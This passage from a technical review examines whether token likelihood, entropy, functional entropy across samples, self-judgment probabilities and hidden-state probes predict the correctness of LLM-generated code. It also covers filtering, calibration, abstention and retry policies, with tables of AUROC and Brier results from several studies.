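There are also few unsolved tasks. GPT-4.1-nano solves 87% of the 200 CodeNet tasks within five attempts, so at most about 25 remain unsolved after 100 attempts. Some of these may have faulty tests or unclear instructions. The same tasks could lower the AUROC for every model, so the seven low values are not independent evidence.

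The near-zero correlations suggest that likelihood had almost no link to the pass rate on CodeNet, rather than a reliably reversed one. They also describe uncertainty averaged over 100 programs for a task, so they don't show how well likelihood ranks individual programs. Campos, Klassert and Ulges (2026), in *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?*, likewise warn that an AUROC pooled over problems mixes how well a signal ranks problems with how well it ranks candidates for the same problem.

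The definition of success may affect results on LiveCodeBench too. *Ensemble-Based Uncertainty Estimation for Code Correctness Estimation* (2026) measures correctness by the share of hidden tests each program passes, and concludes that token-level entropy is not a reliable signal. Bouchard and colleagues required every test to pass and found AUROCs of 0.58 to 0.78 for average token entropy. Differences between models could also explain why the findings differ.

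### Length, memory, tests and temperature

Summed and length-normalised likelihood can fail on different kinds of output. Suppose an unfinished function has 10 tokens at 0.90 and a correct program has 200 tokens at 0.99. The summed NLL is 1.05 for the unfinished function and 2.01 for the correct program, so the unfinished function scores better on the sum. The correct program scores better on the mean. The mean is more vulnerable to repetitive output, because every extra predictable token improves it. Computing both scores can therefore help show what went wrong. The reversed averages on BigCodeBench fit repetition or copying better than brevity alone.

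Long programs are often written for harder problems, but very short ones may be incomplete, so greater length can predict either incorrect or correct code. Ren and colleagues tested a related measure, the variation in length among the 100 programs for each task. It had a higher AUROC than the likelihood baseline in 19 of 28 combinations of model and benchmark.

Memorised solutions would usually make a score look better than it is. Suppose a model has memorised the solutions to 30 of 100 problems and gives those programs the highest scores. It solves half of the other 70, and the score has no signal among them. The overall AUROC is still 0.73:

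$$\frac{30 \times 1 + 35 \times 0.5}{65} \approx 0.73$$

The same score would fall to chance on new problems. A good check is to compare problems of similar difficulty published before and after the model's training data ends. LiveCodeBench suits this because its maintainers keep adding new contest problems. Recitation could also push a score below chance if a benchmark contains slightly altered versions of well-known problems and the model confidently writes the original solutions.

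Faulty tests can reject correct programs as well as accept broken ones. Either error pulls the AUROC towards 0.5 if the mislabelled programs have scores typical of their true class. Rejecting correct programs can push the AUROC below 0.5 only if those programs have unusually good scores.

Bouchard and colleagues' Java benchmark may be faulty. Their five models solve between 51% and 91% of the LiveCodeBench contest problems, but between 48% and 57% of the introductory Java problems. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best at the contest problems, does slightly worse in Java than GPT-4o-mini, the worst at them. This would make sense if vague instructions or faulty translated tests caused many of the Java failures. No method they tested, including those that compare several programs, has an AUROC above 0.705 on the Java benchmark. To confirm that the benchmark is at fault, someone would need to inspect the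 problems that every model fails.

The ranking of programs can change if researchers generate code at one temperature and compute its probabilities at another. For example, a temperature of 0.5 squares the token probabilities and rescales them. This can reorder tokens from different positions, just as sharpening can reorder programs for different problems.

Scoring programs at the generation temperature doesn't always work. Greedy decoding is equivalent to a temperature of zero, at which every chosen token would have a probability of 1, so all programs would tie and the AUROC would be exactly 0.5. Researchers can check for this problem by running the finished programs through the model again and scoring them at several temperatures.

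They should also confirm that the score uses the token the model emitted. Ren and colleagues describe their baseline as using the "generated top-1 token", which is ambiguous when the model samples. If the calculation used the most probable token instead, the score would not reflect the improbable tokens that sometimes make a sampled program incorrect.

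## Is the information missing from the model, or only from its token probabilities?

Other predictors often work on the same programs where likelihood fails, so a model can provide information about correctness that its token probabilities for one program lack. For Gemini 2.5 Pro on Python, likelihood has an AUROC of 0.580, while comparing several of its programs gives 0.829 and asking it whether its program is correct gives 0.815. But a higher AUROC doesn't prove that a model can detect its own mistakes, because many of these predictors mostly identify the problems that the model tends to fail. Comparing programs also doesn't help when the model makes the same mistake in all of them.

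### Comparing several programs

Bouchard and colleagues calculate functional entropy in four steps:

1. The model writes one program by greedy decoding and samples ten more at a temperature of 1.
2. A language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, judges whether pairs of programs would give the same output for every valid input. The first program starts a group. Each later program joins a group if it matches that group's first member, and otherwise starts a new one.
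3. The entropy over the groups is $-\sum_C P(C)\log P(C)$, where $P(C)$ is the share of the eleven programs in group $C$.
4. Dividing by $\log 11$ and subtracting the result from one gives a score between 0 and 1, with higher values for more agreement.

If the groups contain eight, two and one programs, the entropy is 0.76 nats and the score is 0.68. The score is 1 if all the programs behave alike and 0 if no two do.

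The table gives AUROCs averaged over the five models. CodeBLEU measures how similar two programs are in text, syntax and data flow, and it doesn't support SQL.

| Score | Python | Java | SQL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length-normalised likelihood | 0.704 | 0.597 | 0.613 |
| Minimum entropy-based score | 0.776 | 0.651 | 0.676 |
| Probability of "True" | 0.798 | 0.604 | 0.719 |
| Average CodeBLEU similarity to the samples | 0.783 | 0.672 | n/a |
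| Functional entropy | 0.851 | 0.674 | 0.756 |

Functional entropy has the highest average in all three languages, though its lead on Java is tiny. Using five samples instead of ten usually lowers AUROC by only 0.01 to 0.02.

For Gemini 2.5 Pro on Python, much of the information missing from likelihood is in the token probabilities of the original program. The minimum entropy-based score reaches 0.770, about three quarters of the way from likelihood to functional entropy, without any extra samples.

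Judging behaviour also matters less for Pro than for GPT-4o. CodeBLEU similarity has an AUROC of 0.813 for Pro, almost as high as functional entropy. For GPT-4o, CodeBLEU similarity scores 0.744 and functional entropy scores 0.855.

Some ways of comparing a model's programs do little or no better than chance in some tests. One method, common for ordinary language, sorts answers into groups using a model trained to judge whether one sentence implies another. When Bouchard and colleagues applied it to code, it put nearly all the programs in one group, and its AUROC on Python was 0.50 to 0.53 for four of the five models. Campos and colleagues tested EigenScore, which measures how widely a model's internal activations differ among its programs. For Qwen3-Coder-30B, it did no better than chance (0.504) at predicting which LiveCodeBench problems the model would mostly solve, though it reached 0.658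 on BigCodeBench.

The judge in functional entropy makes mistakes too. When the researchers ran the programs, they found that the judge rarely put programs that behaved differently in the same group. But it wrongly separated about 10% to 18% of the Python programs, and possibly as many as 45% of the SQL queries, from others that behaved alike. These false separations make the model look less certain than it is.

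The extra programs are sampled from the model's token probabilities, so functional entropy uses only information contained in those probabilities. Because it also covers token sequences other than the original program, it can reveal uncertainty about the choice of plan even when each program looks certain.

### Counting programs instead of weighting them

A model's probabilities for its programs seem to add little once researchers have grouped the programs by behaviour. Sharma and David generated five programs per problem and compared them by symbolic execution, which runs a program on symbols instead of particular inputs and works out the conditions for each path through the code. The tool searched for an input on which two programs would behave differently, and the programs counted as equivalent if it found none within the time limit.

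They then weighted the programs either equally or by length-normalised probability. The table gives the correlation between the resulting uncertainty and the share of tests passed on easy LiveCodeBench problems. A useful uncertainty score should have a negative correlation.

| Weighting | GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct | CodeGen-6B |
|---|---|---|
| By probability | −0.56 | −0.24 |
| Equal | −0.51 | −0.31 |

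Equal weights did slightly worse for one model and slightly better for the other. Both methods did far better than a response's probability alone, which had correlations of 0.17 and 0.02 with the share of tests passed.

An example from Sharma and David shows how probabilities can hide disagreement between a model's answers. CodeGen wrote three programs for counting passengers over 60, each wrong in a different way. After normalisation, one had a probability of 0.9995. Entropy calculated from the three probabilities would be about 0.005 nats, which suggests near certainty, while weighting the programs equally gives 1.10 nats.

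Sharma and David's own formula gives a high uncertainty of 7.4 for this example because it adds up $-\log p$ for each group without multiplying by $p$. An improbable group therefore adds a lot to the total instead of almost nothing, so the score depends heavily on the number of groups. This may be one reason the choice of weights mattered so little.

*Ensemble-Based Uncertainty Estimation for Code Correctness Estimation* repeats the comparison using the standard entropy formula, seven newer models and twelve programs per problem. It groups programs by running them on generated test inputs. The correlations between entropy and correctness ranged from −0.60 to −0.74, and replacing probability weights with simple counts never changed them by more than 0.006.

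Entropy computed without grouping was much less reliable, with correlations from −0.43 to 0.27. The two strongest correlations were for Qwen3-Coder-485B and gpt-oss-120B, the largest models in the study. This is evidence that the signal doesn't steadily weaken with size, although the models also come from different families.

### Mistakes that one model repeats

Agreement among a model's programs is misleading when the model is consistently wrong. The ensemble study sampled six programs for each easy LiveCodeBench problem and looked at the problems where at least three programs were incorrect. At least five of the six behaved alike on 31% of these problems for GLM4-9B and on 49% for Qwen3-8B. Taking three programs from each model instead reduced the share to 6%, so the two models seldom made the same mistake.

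The study's proposed score combines programs from two models and computes the entropy over all the groups. This equals the average entropy within each model plus a term for disagreement between them:

$$H_{\text{ensemble}} = \tfrac{1}{2}(H_1 + H_2) + D$$

Suppose each model always repeats one mistake, but the mistakes differ. Then $H_1$ and $H_2$ are both zero, but $D$ is 0.69 nats, so the combined score reflects the uncertainty. If both models repeat the same mistake, $D$ is also zero and the result looks the same as when both are right.

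Combining gpt-oss-20B with Qwen3-Coder-30B strengthened the correlation with correctness from −0.596 for gpt-oss-20B alone to −0.712. Adding GLM4-9B to Qwen3-8B strengthened it from −0.674 to −0.740, but GLM4-9B alone had −0.737. Adding a second model from the same family to gpt-oss-120B didn't strengthen it. These comparisons aren't exact because the combined score predicts the average correctness of both models' programs, while each single-model score predicts the correctness of one model's programs.

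When a second model is needed to expose a repeated mistake, sampling a few more programs from the first model would probably not have helped. The first model may still give some indication of the mistake in another way, such as when a user asks it to check the program.

### Asking the model whether its program is correct

A simple form of self-assessment is to show the model its program and ask whether the program is correct. The score is the probability the model assigns to the answer "True". This is also a token probability, but it is for the verdict rather than the code. A model can therefore assign high probabilities to every token of a faulty program and still assign a low probability to "True".

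In Bouchard and colleagues' tests, this score's performance varied a lot between languages and models. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had an AUROC of 0.830 on Python but 0.548 on Java. On SQL, GPT-4o reached 0.818, the best result of any method for that model, while Gemini 2.5 Flash reached 0.647. Asking models to choose a confidence level in words usually gave worse results, with AUROCs from 0.535 to 0.795.

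The probability can rank programs reasonably well even when the model's yes-or-no verdicts are poor. Campos and colleagues asked two open models to judge their own programs with a single "Yes" or "No":

| Model | Benchmark | Programs that passed | Programs the model accepted | AUROC of "Yes" probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | LiveCodeBench | 55% | 58% | 0.815 |
| | BigCodeBench | 40% | 72% | about 0.65 |
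| gpt-oss-20b | LiveCodeBench | 80% | 45% | about 0.72 |
| | BigCodeBench | 46% | 43% | about 0.65 |

Qwen3-Coder-30B accepted far too many programs on BigCodeBench, and gpt-oss-20b rejected far too many on LiveCodeBench. A different threshold could correct some of these errors without changing the ranking.

The test may underestimate gpt-oss-20b, which normally reasons before answering. On a sample of 498 programs, letting it reason raised the AUROC from 0.68 to 0.73. This took a median of about 1,100 extra tokens per program, whereas the check without reasoning takes very little compute.

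### Reading a model's internal activations

At each layer, a language model represents every token as a list of numbers called its hidden state. A hidden-state probe is a small classifier that uses these numbers to predict whether the code is correct. Training a probe requires open weights and a set of programs with known test results.

Ribeiro, Spiess and colleagues used a related method in the 2025 study that included the four-way choice between prewritten programs. For each task, they compared the model's hidden states for a correct and an incorrect program to find a direction that separated them. The program furthest along that direction counted as the model's choice. The method did better than likelihood, but they left open whether it detects something about the code's logic or only surface patterns.

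*On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness* (Ribeiro, Abdulsattar and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up study, reports that the best accuracies in the earlier work ranged from 41% to 63%, depending on the model and benchmark, compared with 25% for a random choice. The new study varied the method for calculating the direction, the tokens read and the wording of the prompt. On BigCodeBench, the earlier setup picked the correct program about 40% to 43% of the time, while the best setup, which averaged the hidden states over the whole program, reached 71% to 77%. On HumanEval, reading only the last token usually worked better.

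Like the likelihood results, these results may partly reflect who wrote the programs, because a probe trained on such pairs could learn to recognise the benchmark's reference solutions.

Ribeiro and colleagues made incorrect programs by introducing one small fault into each reference solution, for example by changing `==` to `!=`, and calculated a new direction from the pairs of correct and faulty programs. On BigCodeBench, this direction was 83.3% accurate on unseen pairs of the same kind. But on the benchmark's usual four-way choice it picked the correct program only 19.6% of the time, which is worse than chance, while directions from ordinary pairs averaged 56.7%. On HumanEval the difference was much smaller, with 47.6% for the new direction and 52.8% for the ordinary ones.

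Ribeiro and colleagues suggest that distinguishing a program from a slightly altered copy is a different task from judging an independent attempt. Authorship could also explain the drop, since a reference solution and its altered copy have nearly the same style. If so, adding faulty programs that a language model had rewritten should have raised accuracy on BigCodeBench by restoring some of the difference in style, but accuracy stayed at 19.0%. The rewritten programs may have kept much of the original style, so this result doesn't rule out authorship.

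### Correct programs or easy problems?

Probes can predict whether a model's code will be correct before the model writes any. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (Di Cicco, 2026) tested Qwen3-4B on 444 LiveCodeBench problems. The probe read only the hidden state at the end of the prompt, and its AUROC for predicting whether the first attempt would pass was 0.881.

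Longer prompts tend to describe harder problems, so Di Cicco checked whether the probe was just detecting length. Prompt length alone had an AUROC of 0.657. Di Cicco then fitted a straight line relating each of the 2,560 numbers in the hidden state to prompt length, subtracted the fitted values and trained the probe on what remained. The AUROC fell only to 0.842.

Length therefore explains little of the result, but problem difficulty could explain nearly all of it. The benchmark labels its problems easy, medium or hard, and Di Cicco didn't control for those labels. A probe that reads only the prompt can't detect a mistake in a program the model hasn't written yet.

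A master's thesis, *Introspective Uncertainty Estimation for LLM-Based Code Generation*, found a similar pattern with probes on different parts of the response. For Qwen3-Coder on LiveCodeBench, the best probes had AUROCs of 0.906 at the last token of the code and 0.864 at the first token of the response. Neither using the entire sequence of hidden states nor keeping only the high-entropy positions consistently improved on using a single token.

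To test how much of a probe's success depends on the problem, Campos and colleagues measured AUROC both over all programs and over pairs of programs for the same problem. They trained and tested on different problems in the same language, and averaged the results over Python, C++ and Java.

| Model | Position the probe reads | AUROC, all programs | AUROC, same problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | End of the prompt | 0.891 | 0.514 |
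| | End of the code | 0.895 | 0.620 |
| | End of a request to judge the program | 0.886 | 0.553 |
| gpt-oss-20b | End of the prompt | 0.720 | 0.524 |
| | End of the code | 0.864 | 0.781 |
| | End of a request to judge the program | 0.851 | 0.772 |

For Qwen3-Coder-30B, reading the code barely improved the overall result. Despite an overall AUROC of 0.895, the probe was only modestly better than chance at choosing between two programs for the same problem. For gpt-oss-20b, reading the code helped a lot. The probe's AUROC within the same problem was 0.781, which can't come from differences in problem difficulty, so this model's hidden states contain information about particular programs.

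The gpt-oss-20b probe didn't transfer well to a new programming language. When Campos and colleagues trained it in one language and tested it in another, its same-problem AUROC fell to 0.623.

Probes generally transfer poorly. The next table compares the probability of "Yes", which needs no labelled training data, with a probe applied to the request to judge the program.

| Test | Qwen3-Coder-30B: probe | Qwen3-Coder-30B: "Yes" | gpt-oss-20b: probe | gpt-oss-20b: "Yes" |
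|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same language | 0.878 | 0.759 | 0.859 | 0.696 |
| New language | 0.790 | 0.755 | 0.693 | 0.691 |
| LiveCodeBench to BigCodeBench | 0.656 | 0.650 | 0.575 | 0.648 |
| BigCodeBench to LiveCodeBench | 0.697 | 0.815 | 0.690 | 0.721 |

The probe is much better than the simple question on programs like those it was trained on. It loses most of that advantage in a new language, and on a new benchmark the simple question is usually as good or better. A developer without labelled programs from the intended setting would therefore gain little from a probe.

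Campos and colleagues also looked for the part of the hidden state that determines a model's verdict. They copied a small part of the hidden state from one judgment into another and checked whether the verdict changed to match. In some layers of gpt-oss-20b, it did more than 90% of the time. Although this part could control the verdict, it predicted whether verdicts would be right in a new language only slightly better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.52 to 0.58.

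### Predicting which lines need editing

Finding the faulty lines requires more detailed information than predicting whether a whole program passes. Gros and Devanbu collected small repairs to failing programs and trained probes to predict which lines the repairs would change. Each probe reduced every token's hidden state to 32 numbers, took the maximum of each number across the tokens in a line, and converted those maximums into a probability that the line would change.

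The probes read hidden states from Qwen2.5-Coder models with 0.5 or 7 billion parameters, even when GPT-4o had written the code. These are the AUROCs for distinguishing lines that stayed the same from lines that needed editing:

| Predictor | GPT-4o's programs | Qwen2.5-Coder-7B's programs |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest token probability in the line | 0.61 | 0.55 |
| Comparison with other samples | 0.72 | 0.72 |
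| Stated confidence in each line | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| Probe of the 0.5B model | 0.76 | 0.82 |
| Probe of the 7B model | 0.78 | 0.83 |

Every alternative did much better than token probability. But the test pooled working and failing programs from four benchmarks, so a predictor could score well by separating failing programs from working ones, or benchmarks where more lines needed editing from the rest, without locating faults inside a program.

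The probes' advantage over token probability shrank when Gros and Devanbu trained them on three benchmarks and tested them on the fourth. For GPT-4o's programs, the average AUROC over the four held-out benchmarks was 0.63 for the smaller probe, 0.60 for the larger one, and 0.63 for token probability. On HumanEval+, token probability was clearly better, at 0.70 against 0.55 for both probes. For Qwen2.5-Coder-7B's programs, the larger probe kept most of its lead, averaging 0.70 against 0.56 for token probability.

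*Introspective Uncertainty Estimation* also ranked lines by suspicion within programs already known to be wrong. In its best setting, at least one of the three most suspicious lines was faulty in 81% of programs. How this compares with chance depends on the share of lines that are faulty. Three random lines would include a faulty one about 27% of the time if one line in ten is faulty, but about 78% of the time if four in ten are.

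Gros and Devanbu's results also show that a successful probe may reveal little about the model that wrote the code. Their probes of GPT-4o's programs didn't use GPT-4o's hidden states, so their success can't show what information GPT-4o contained. For Qwen2.5-Coder-7B's programs, using the much smaller 0.5B model to read them worked almost as well as using the 7B model's own hidden states. Much of the useful information may therefore be in the program's text, which makes it available to other models.

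## What decisions can such a score support?

A score with an AUROC between 0.55 and 0.75 can help select a set of programs that pass more often than average, if the user is willing to reject many working ones. It is usually too weak to give a useful probability that a particular program works, and there is little evidence that it can be used to decide when a model should try again. Even filtering can make results worse, so developers need to test it on their own model and problems.

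### Accepting only the most certain programs

How much a filter helps depends on the AUROC, the model's pass rate and the share of programs the filter keeps. The table shows the expected pass rate among kept programs for a model that solves half its problems, assuming that scores for passing and failing programs follow bell curves of equal width.

| AUROC | Keeping the most certain half | Keeping the most certain tenth |
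|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 54% | 58% |
| 0.60 | 57% | 65% |
| 0.65 | 61% | 73% |
| 0.70 | 64% | 80% |
| 0.75 | 68% | 86% |

At an AUROC of 0.60, keeping only the most certain tenth of programs raises the pass rate by 15 points but discards 87% of the working ones. The same score could help a reviewer decide what to check first, since about 65% of the least certain tenth would fail.

Rathnasuriya and Yang tested such filters using average token probability. On MBPP+, CodeLlama's pass rate rose from 46.0% to 65.8% when they kept only the top 10%, and Qwen2.5-Coder's rose from 65.9% to 80.0% when they kept only the top 25%. OpenCoder, which had the highest pass rate of the four models, did not improve. It solved 71.2% of all the problems, 71.1% of those in the top 10% and 67.4% of those in the top 25%.

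For CodeLlama, the top 10% of MBPP+ is only 38 programs, of which 25 passed. With an AUROC of 0.568, one would expect 21 or 22 to pass, so luck may have contributed to the gain. The filter also rejected 149 of CodeLlama's 174 working programs. On BigCodeBench, where the score is reversed for CodeLlama and Qwen2.5-Coder, the top 10% contained no working programs from either model.

Some users may want to limit the risk of failure instead of keeping a fixed share of programs. In *Task Abstention for Large Language Models in Code Generation*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) use labelled problems to choose a threshold that should keep the average risk below a limit with 90% confidence. Their rules accept or refuse whole tasks. The risk of an accepted task is the probability that three sampled programs all fail, and the risk of a refused task is counted as zero.

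They set the limit at 0.2 and tested Qwen2.5-Coder-32B on MBPP. A rule based on perplexity had to refuse more than 80% of the tasks, compared with 30% for a rule that ran the model's programs on generated tests and checked whether they agreed. The perplexity rule's result is no evidence that it refused the right tasks, because refusing 80% of tasks at random would also keep the average risk within 0.2, even if the model failed all the others. Sharma and David also had more success with a rule that compared several programs, which reduced the false positive rate to near zero.

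Switching to another model is sometimes better than filtering by likelihood. In Bouchard and colleagues' study, GPT-4o-mini solves 21% of the SQL problems, and its likelihood predicts correctness with an AUROC of 0.678. Under the bell-curve assumption, keeping the most certain half of its queries would raise the pass rate to about 29%. Gemini 2.5 Flash solves 45% without any filter. Bouchard and colleagues also recommend switching models rather than filtering when accuracy is low enough.

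### Turning scores into probabilities

A reliable probability of success would help developers decide how carefully to review code, as well as whether to accept it. *Calibration and Correctness of Language Models for Code* (Spiess, Gros and colleagues, 2024) suggests that developers could review high-probability code lightly, check medium-probability code carefully and reject the rest.

The Brier score measures the error in such probabilities. If program $i$ has a predicted probability $p_i$, and $z_i$ is 1 if it passes and 0 if it fails, then

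$$B = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i-z_i)^2, \qquad \text{skill} = 1-\frac{B}{r(1-r)}$$

where $r$ is the pass rate and $r(1-r)$ is the Brier score from predicting $r$ for every program. The Brier skill score is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for no improvement over that constant prediction and negative for predictions that do worse.

Platt scaling converts a score $s$ into a probability by fitting $a$ and $b$ in the curve $1/(1+e^{-(as+b)})$ to programs with known results. For CodeLlama on BigCodeBench, it reduced the Brier score from 0.856 to 0.061. The Brier score started so high because CodeLlama's average token probability was about 0.96, while only 6.6% of its programs passed. Predicting 6.6% every time would also give a Brier score of 0.061, and the skill score rose from −12.926 to only 0.001. As on MBPP+, scaling fixed the calibration but not the ranking.

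A low skill score doesn't always mean the ranking is useless. On the same bell-curve assumption, a perfectly calibrated score with an AUROC of 0.60 has a skill of about 0.03 when half the programs pass, but less than 0.01 when only 6.6% do. With a 50% pass rate, the skill rises to about 0.12 at an AUROC of 0.70 and 0.19 at 0.75. The highest skill Rathnasuriya and Yang found on MBPP+ was 0.041, for Qwen2.5-Coder. Spiess and colleagues report that the German weather service treats 0.05 as the minimum for a good forecast.

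Spiess and colleagues tested three older models on HumanEval, MBPP and DyPyBench. In DyPyBench, a model fills in one line of a real Python project, and the project's tests check the result. The table shows the skill of average token probability before and after Platt scaling.

| Model | DyPyBench | HumanEval | MBPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | −0.87 → 0.08 | −0.18 → −0.02 | −0.09 → 0.00 |
| Codex | −1.07 → 0.09 | −0.38 → 0.14 | −0.03 → 0.12 |
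| CodeGen2-16B | −1.16 → 0.07 | −2.39 → 0.03 | −1.80 → 0.00 |

After Platt scaling, all three models had some skill at completing lines, but only Codex had much skill at writing whole functions. Scaling also reduced the average expected calibration error across all the scores tested from 0.32 to 0.03. Spiess and colleagues warn that this reduction can be misleading. If a score contains no information, scaling moves every prediction close to the pass rate, which makes the calibration error almost zero.

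Rescaling is more promising when a score ranks programs well but is poorly calibrated. For Gemini 2.5 Pro on Python, the lowest token probability has an AUROC of 0.762 but a calibration error of 0.824, because even working programs usually contain a very improbable token. Bouchard and colleagues didn't rescale their scores, so it is unclear how much skill this score would have after rescaling.

A single curve may also be too simple if a model is overconfident on some kinds of problem and underconfident on others. *Fine-grained Approaches for Confidence Calibration of LLMs in Automated Code Revision* (2026) proposes fitting separate curves to clusters of similar cases. Separate curves can change the order of programs from different clusters, which a single rising curve cannot do, so they could improve ranking as well as calibration. But each curve needs enough labelled examples. Spiess and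 colleagues found that even one curve could need more than 64 examples to achieve positive skill, and that results kept improving with hundreds.

### Triggering a second attempt

A second attempt helps only if the score identifies failing programs and the new programs are better. Suppose 60 of a model's 100 programs work, and a score flags 20 working and 20 failing ones, which is roughly consistent with an AUROC of 0.62. The model rewrites all 40. If the rewrites succeed for 80% of the 20 working programs and 15% of the 20 failing ones, the model loses four working programs and gains three.

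*When Uncertainty Isn't Enough* tested this approach on three small models with 1.3 to 3 billion parameters. On HumanEval, the correlation between mean token entropy and correctness ranged from −0.22 to −0.42, equivalent to AUROCs of roughly 0.63 to 0.74 if the scores follow bell curves. A score called "P(True)" predicted correctness much better for two of the models, but it can't replace testing because it is the share of sampled programs that pass the tests.

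The researchers triggered new attempts with a hidden-state probe instead of token entropy. They had trained the probe to predict whether a model's programs would behave differently from one another, and its correlations with correctness were also weak, from −0.20 to −0.48. They compared three policies:

- **Uncertainty-based correction:** the model samples new programs until the probe's uncertainty falls below a threshold, up to a limit of five attempts.
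- **Adaptive decoding:** the probe reads the hidden state at the start of generation, and if uncertainty is high, the model switches to a decoding method that uses entropy thresholds.
- **Verification-based correction:** the model samples new programs until one passes the tests, with the same limit of five.

The table shows the change in the percentage of problems solved, compared with one greedy attempt.

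| Benchmark | Model | Uncertainty-based | Adaptive decoding | Verification-based |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | Llama-3.2-3B | −9.7 | +3.2 | +6.5 |
| | Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | −3.2 | −3.2 | +6.5 |
| | DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B | −3.2 | −6.5 | +25.8 |
| BigCodeBench | Llama-3.2-3B | −3.2 | −2.6 | +9.7 |
| | Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | −3.9 | −4.5 | +7.7 |
| | DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B | +5.8 | +0.7 | +20.0 |

Uncertainty-based correction took 2.5 to 4.6 times as long as a single attempt and did worse in five of six cases. Adaptive decoding did worse than a single attempt in four of six. The abstract on the ICML workshop page gives counts of 11 of 12 and 10 of 12, which don't match these results.

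The evidence that uncertainty-based correction does harm is weaker than it looks in the table. The HumanEval test used only 31 problems, so a drop of 3.2 percentage points is one problem. Over both benchmarks and all three models, uncertainty-based correction solved seven fewer problems out of 558. It took extra time without improving the overall result, but this doesn't establish that such a trigger usually makes results worse.

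The success of verification-based correction is also unsurprising, because it appears to use the same tests that determine the final result. It therefore keeps every program that already passes and cannot lower the pass rate. A user with incomplete tests should expect a smaller gain.

Other methods use entropy to trigger extra computation during generation, and *When Uncertainty Isn't Enough* cites two with reported gains. AdaDec pauses when entropy is high and looks ahead before choosing a token, with a reported gain of 15.5% on HumanEval and MBPP. UnCert-CoT has the model write out its reasoning when entropy is high at the start of a line, with a reported gain of 6.1% on the MHPP benchmark. These methods may work better because they intervene while the program is being written instead of discarding complete programs. But adaptive decoding based on AdaDec's approach mostly made results worse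 in the newer study, so the benefit seems to depend on the setup.

### Estimating average accuracy over a batch

A developer may want to know what share of a week's programs work, without needing to know which ones. In *Entropy Sentinel*, Memoli Buffa and Del Corro (2026) estimate the share of correct answers in batches of maths and science answers. They compute the entropy at each token from the 20 most probable options, then summarise each answer with statistics such as the mean, maximum and spread. A classifier trained on labelled answers converts these statistics into a probability that the answer is correct. The average of these probabilities is the batch's estimated accuracy.

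They tested nine models on ten benchmarks. In one setup, they trained the classifier on an easy benchmark and a very hard one, then estimated accuracy on the other eight. The average error ranged from 3 percentage points for Phi-3.5-mini to 15 for gpt-oss-20b. For eight of the nine models, the rank correlation between estimated and true accuracy was at least 0.90, so the method was often better at finding the weakest areas than at estimating their exact accuracy.

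The choice of training data mattered more than the type of classifier. The median error was 20 to 27 points, depending on the model, with one training benchmark and 6 to 16 points with four. Training only on easy or only on hard benchmarks also gave worse estimates.

Averaging many predictions removes much of their random error, but not an error they share. Suppose a calibrated score has an AUROC of 0.60 at a pass rate of 50%, so its skill is about 0.03. The pass rate then falls to 30%, while passing and failing programs keep the same score distributions. The average predicted probability would fall by only 0.03 × 20 = 0.6 percentage points. Even with an AUROC of 0.75, it would fall by only about 4 points. To track accuracy well, the scores must also change with the difficulty of the problems.

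The individual signals in *Entropy Sentinel* were often stronger than those found in code. For example, the total entropy of an answer had AUROCs of 0.76 to 0.82 for Phi-3.5-mini on three benchmarks. Memoli Buffa and Del Corro didn't test code, but Rathnasuriya and Yang's results can be used to check roughly whether average token probability follows the pass rate from one coding benchmark to another. Each cell gives the pass rate, then the average token probability over all programs.

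| Model | HumanEval+ | MBPP+ | BigCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama | 34.1%, 0.958 | 46.0%, 0.922 | 6.5%, 0.955 |
| DeepSeek-Coder | 70.1%, 0.949 | 66.1%, 0.942 | 20.6%, 0.910 |
| OpenCoder | 78.0%, 0.954 | 71.2%, 0.923 | 23.8%, 0.934 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder | 71.3%, 0.944 | 65.9%, 0.894 | 8.2%, 0.918 |

Only DeepSeek-Coder's averages put the three benchmarks in the right order. The other three models were more confident on BigCodeBench than on MBPP+, although they solved far fewer of its problems. Broken or repetitive outputs may explain some of this, and a classifier that uses several entropy statistics might do better. *Entropy Sentinel* would be easy to test on code because benchmark tests already provide the labels.

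### Checking a threshold before using it again

Developers should recheck a threshold whenever they change the model, update it, switch programming languages or use it for a different kind of work. Rathnasuriya and Yang give similar advice. They found that instruction tuning reversed the direction of DeepSeek-Coder's score on MBPP+, so a filter tuned on one version could favour the wrong programs in the other.

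A change of task can be just as damaging. When Spiess and colleagues fitted Platt scaling to line completion and applied it to writing functions, the average skill score was −1.28, compared with 0.12 when they fitted it to writing functions. *When Uncertainty Isn't Enough* also took its adaptive decoding thresholds from a different dataset, and suggests this is why they worked poorly on HumanEval.

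Rules that run code can have the same problem. Zhou and colleagues tested one such rule on HumanEval with Qwen2.5-Coder. When they had calibrated the rule on HumanEval itself, 73% of its refusals were justified, but when they had calibrated it on MBPP, only 41% were. For the other three models, the share fell much less or rose.

To check a threshold, a developer can run the model on problems typical of the intended work, test the programs and compare the pass rates of those scoring above and below the threshold. At an AUROC of 0.60 and an overall pass rate of 50%, a threshold that splits the programs in half should give pass rates of about 57% and 43%. With 100 programs, this 14-point gap has a standard error of about 10 points, so the developer could easily miss it. With 400, the standard error is about 5 points, which is small enough to detect the gap most of the time.
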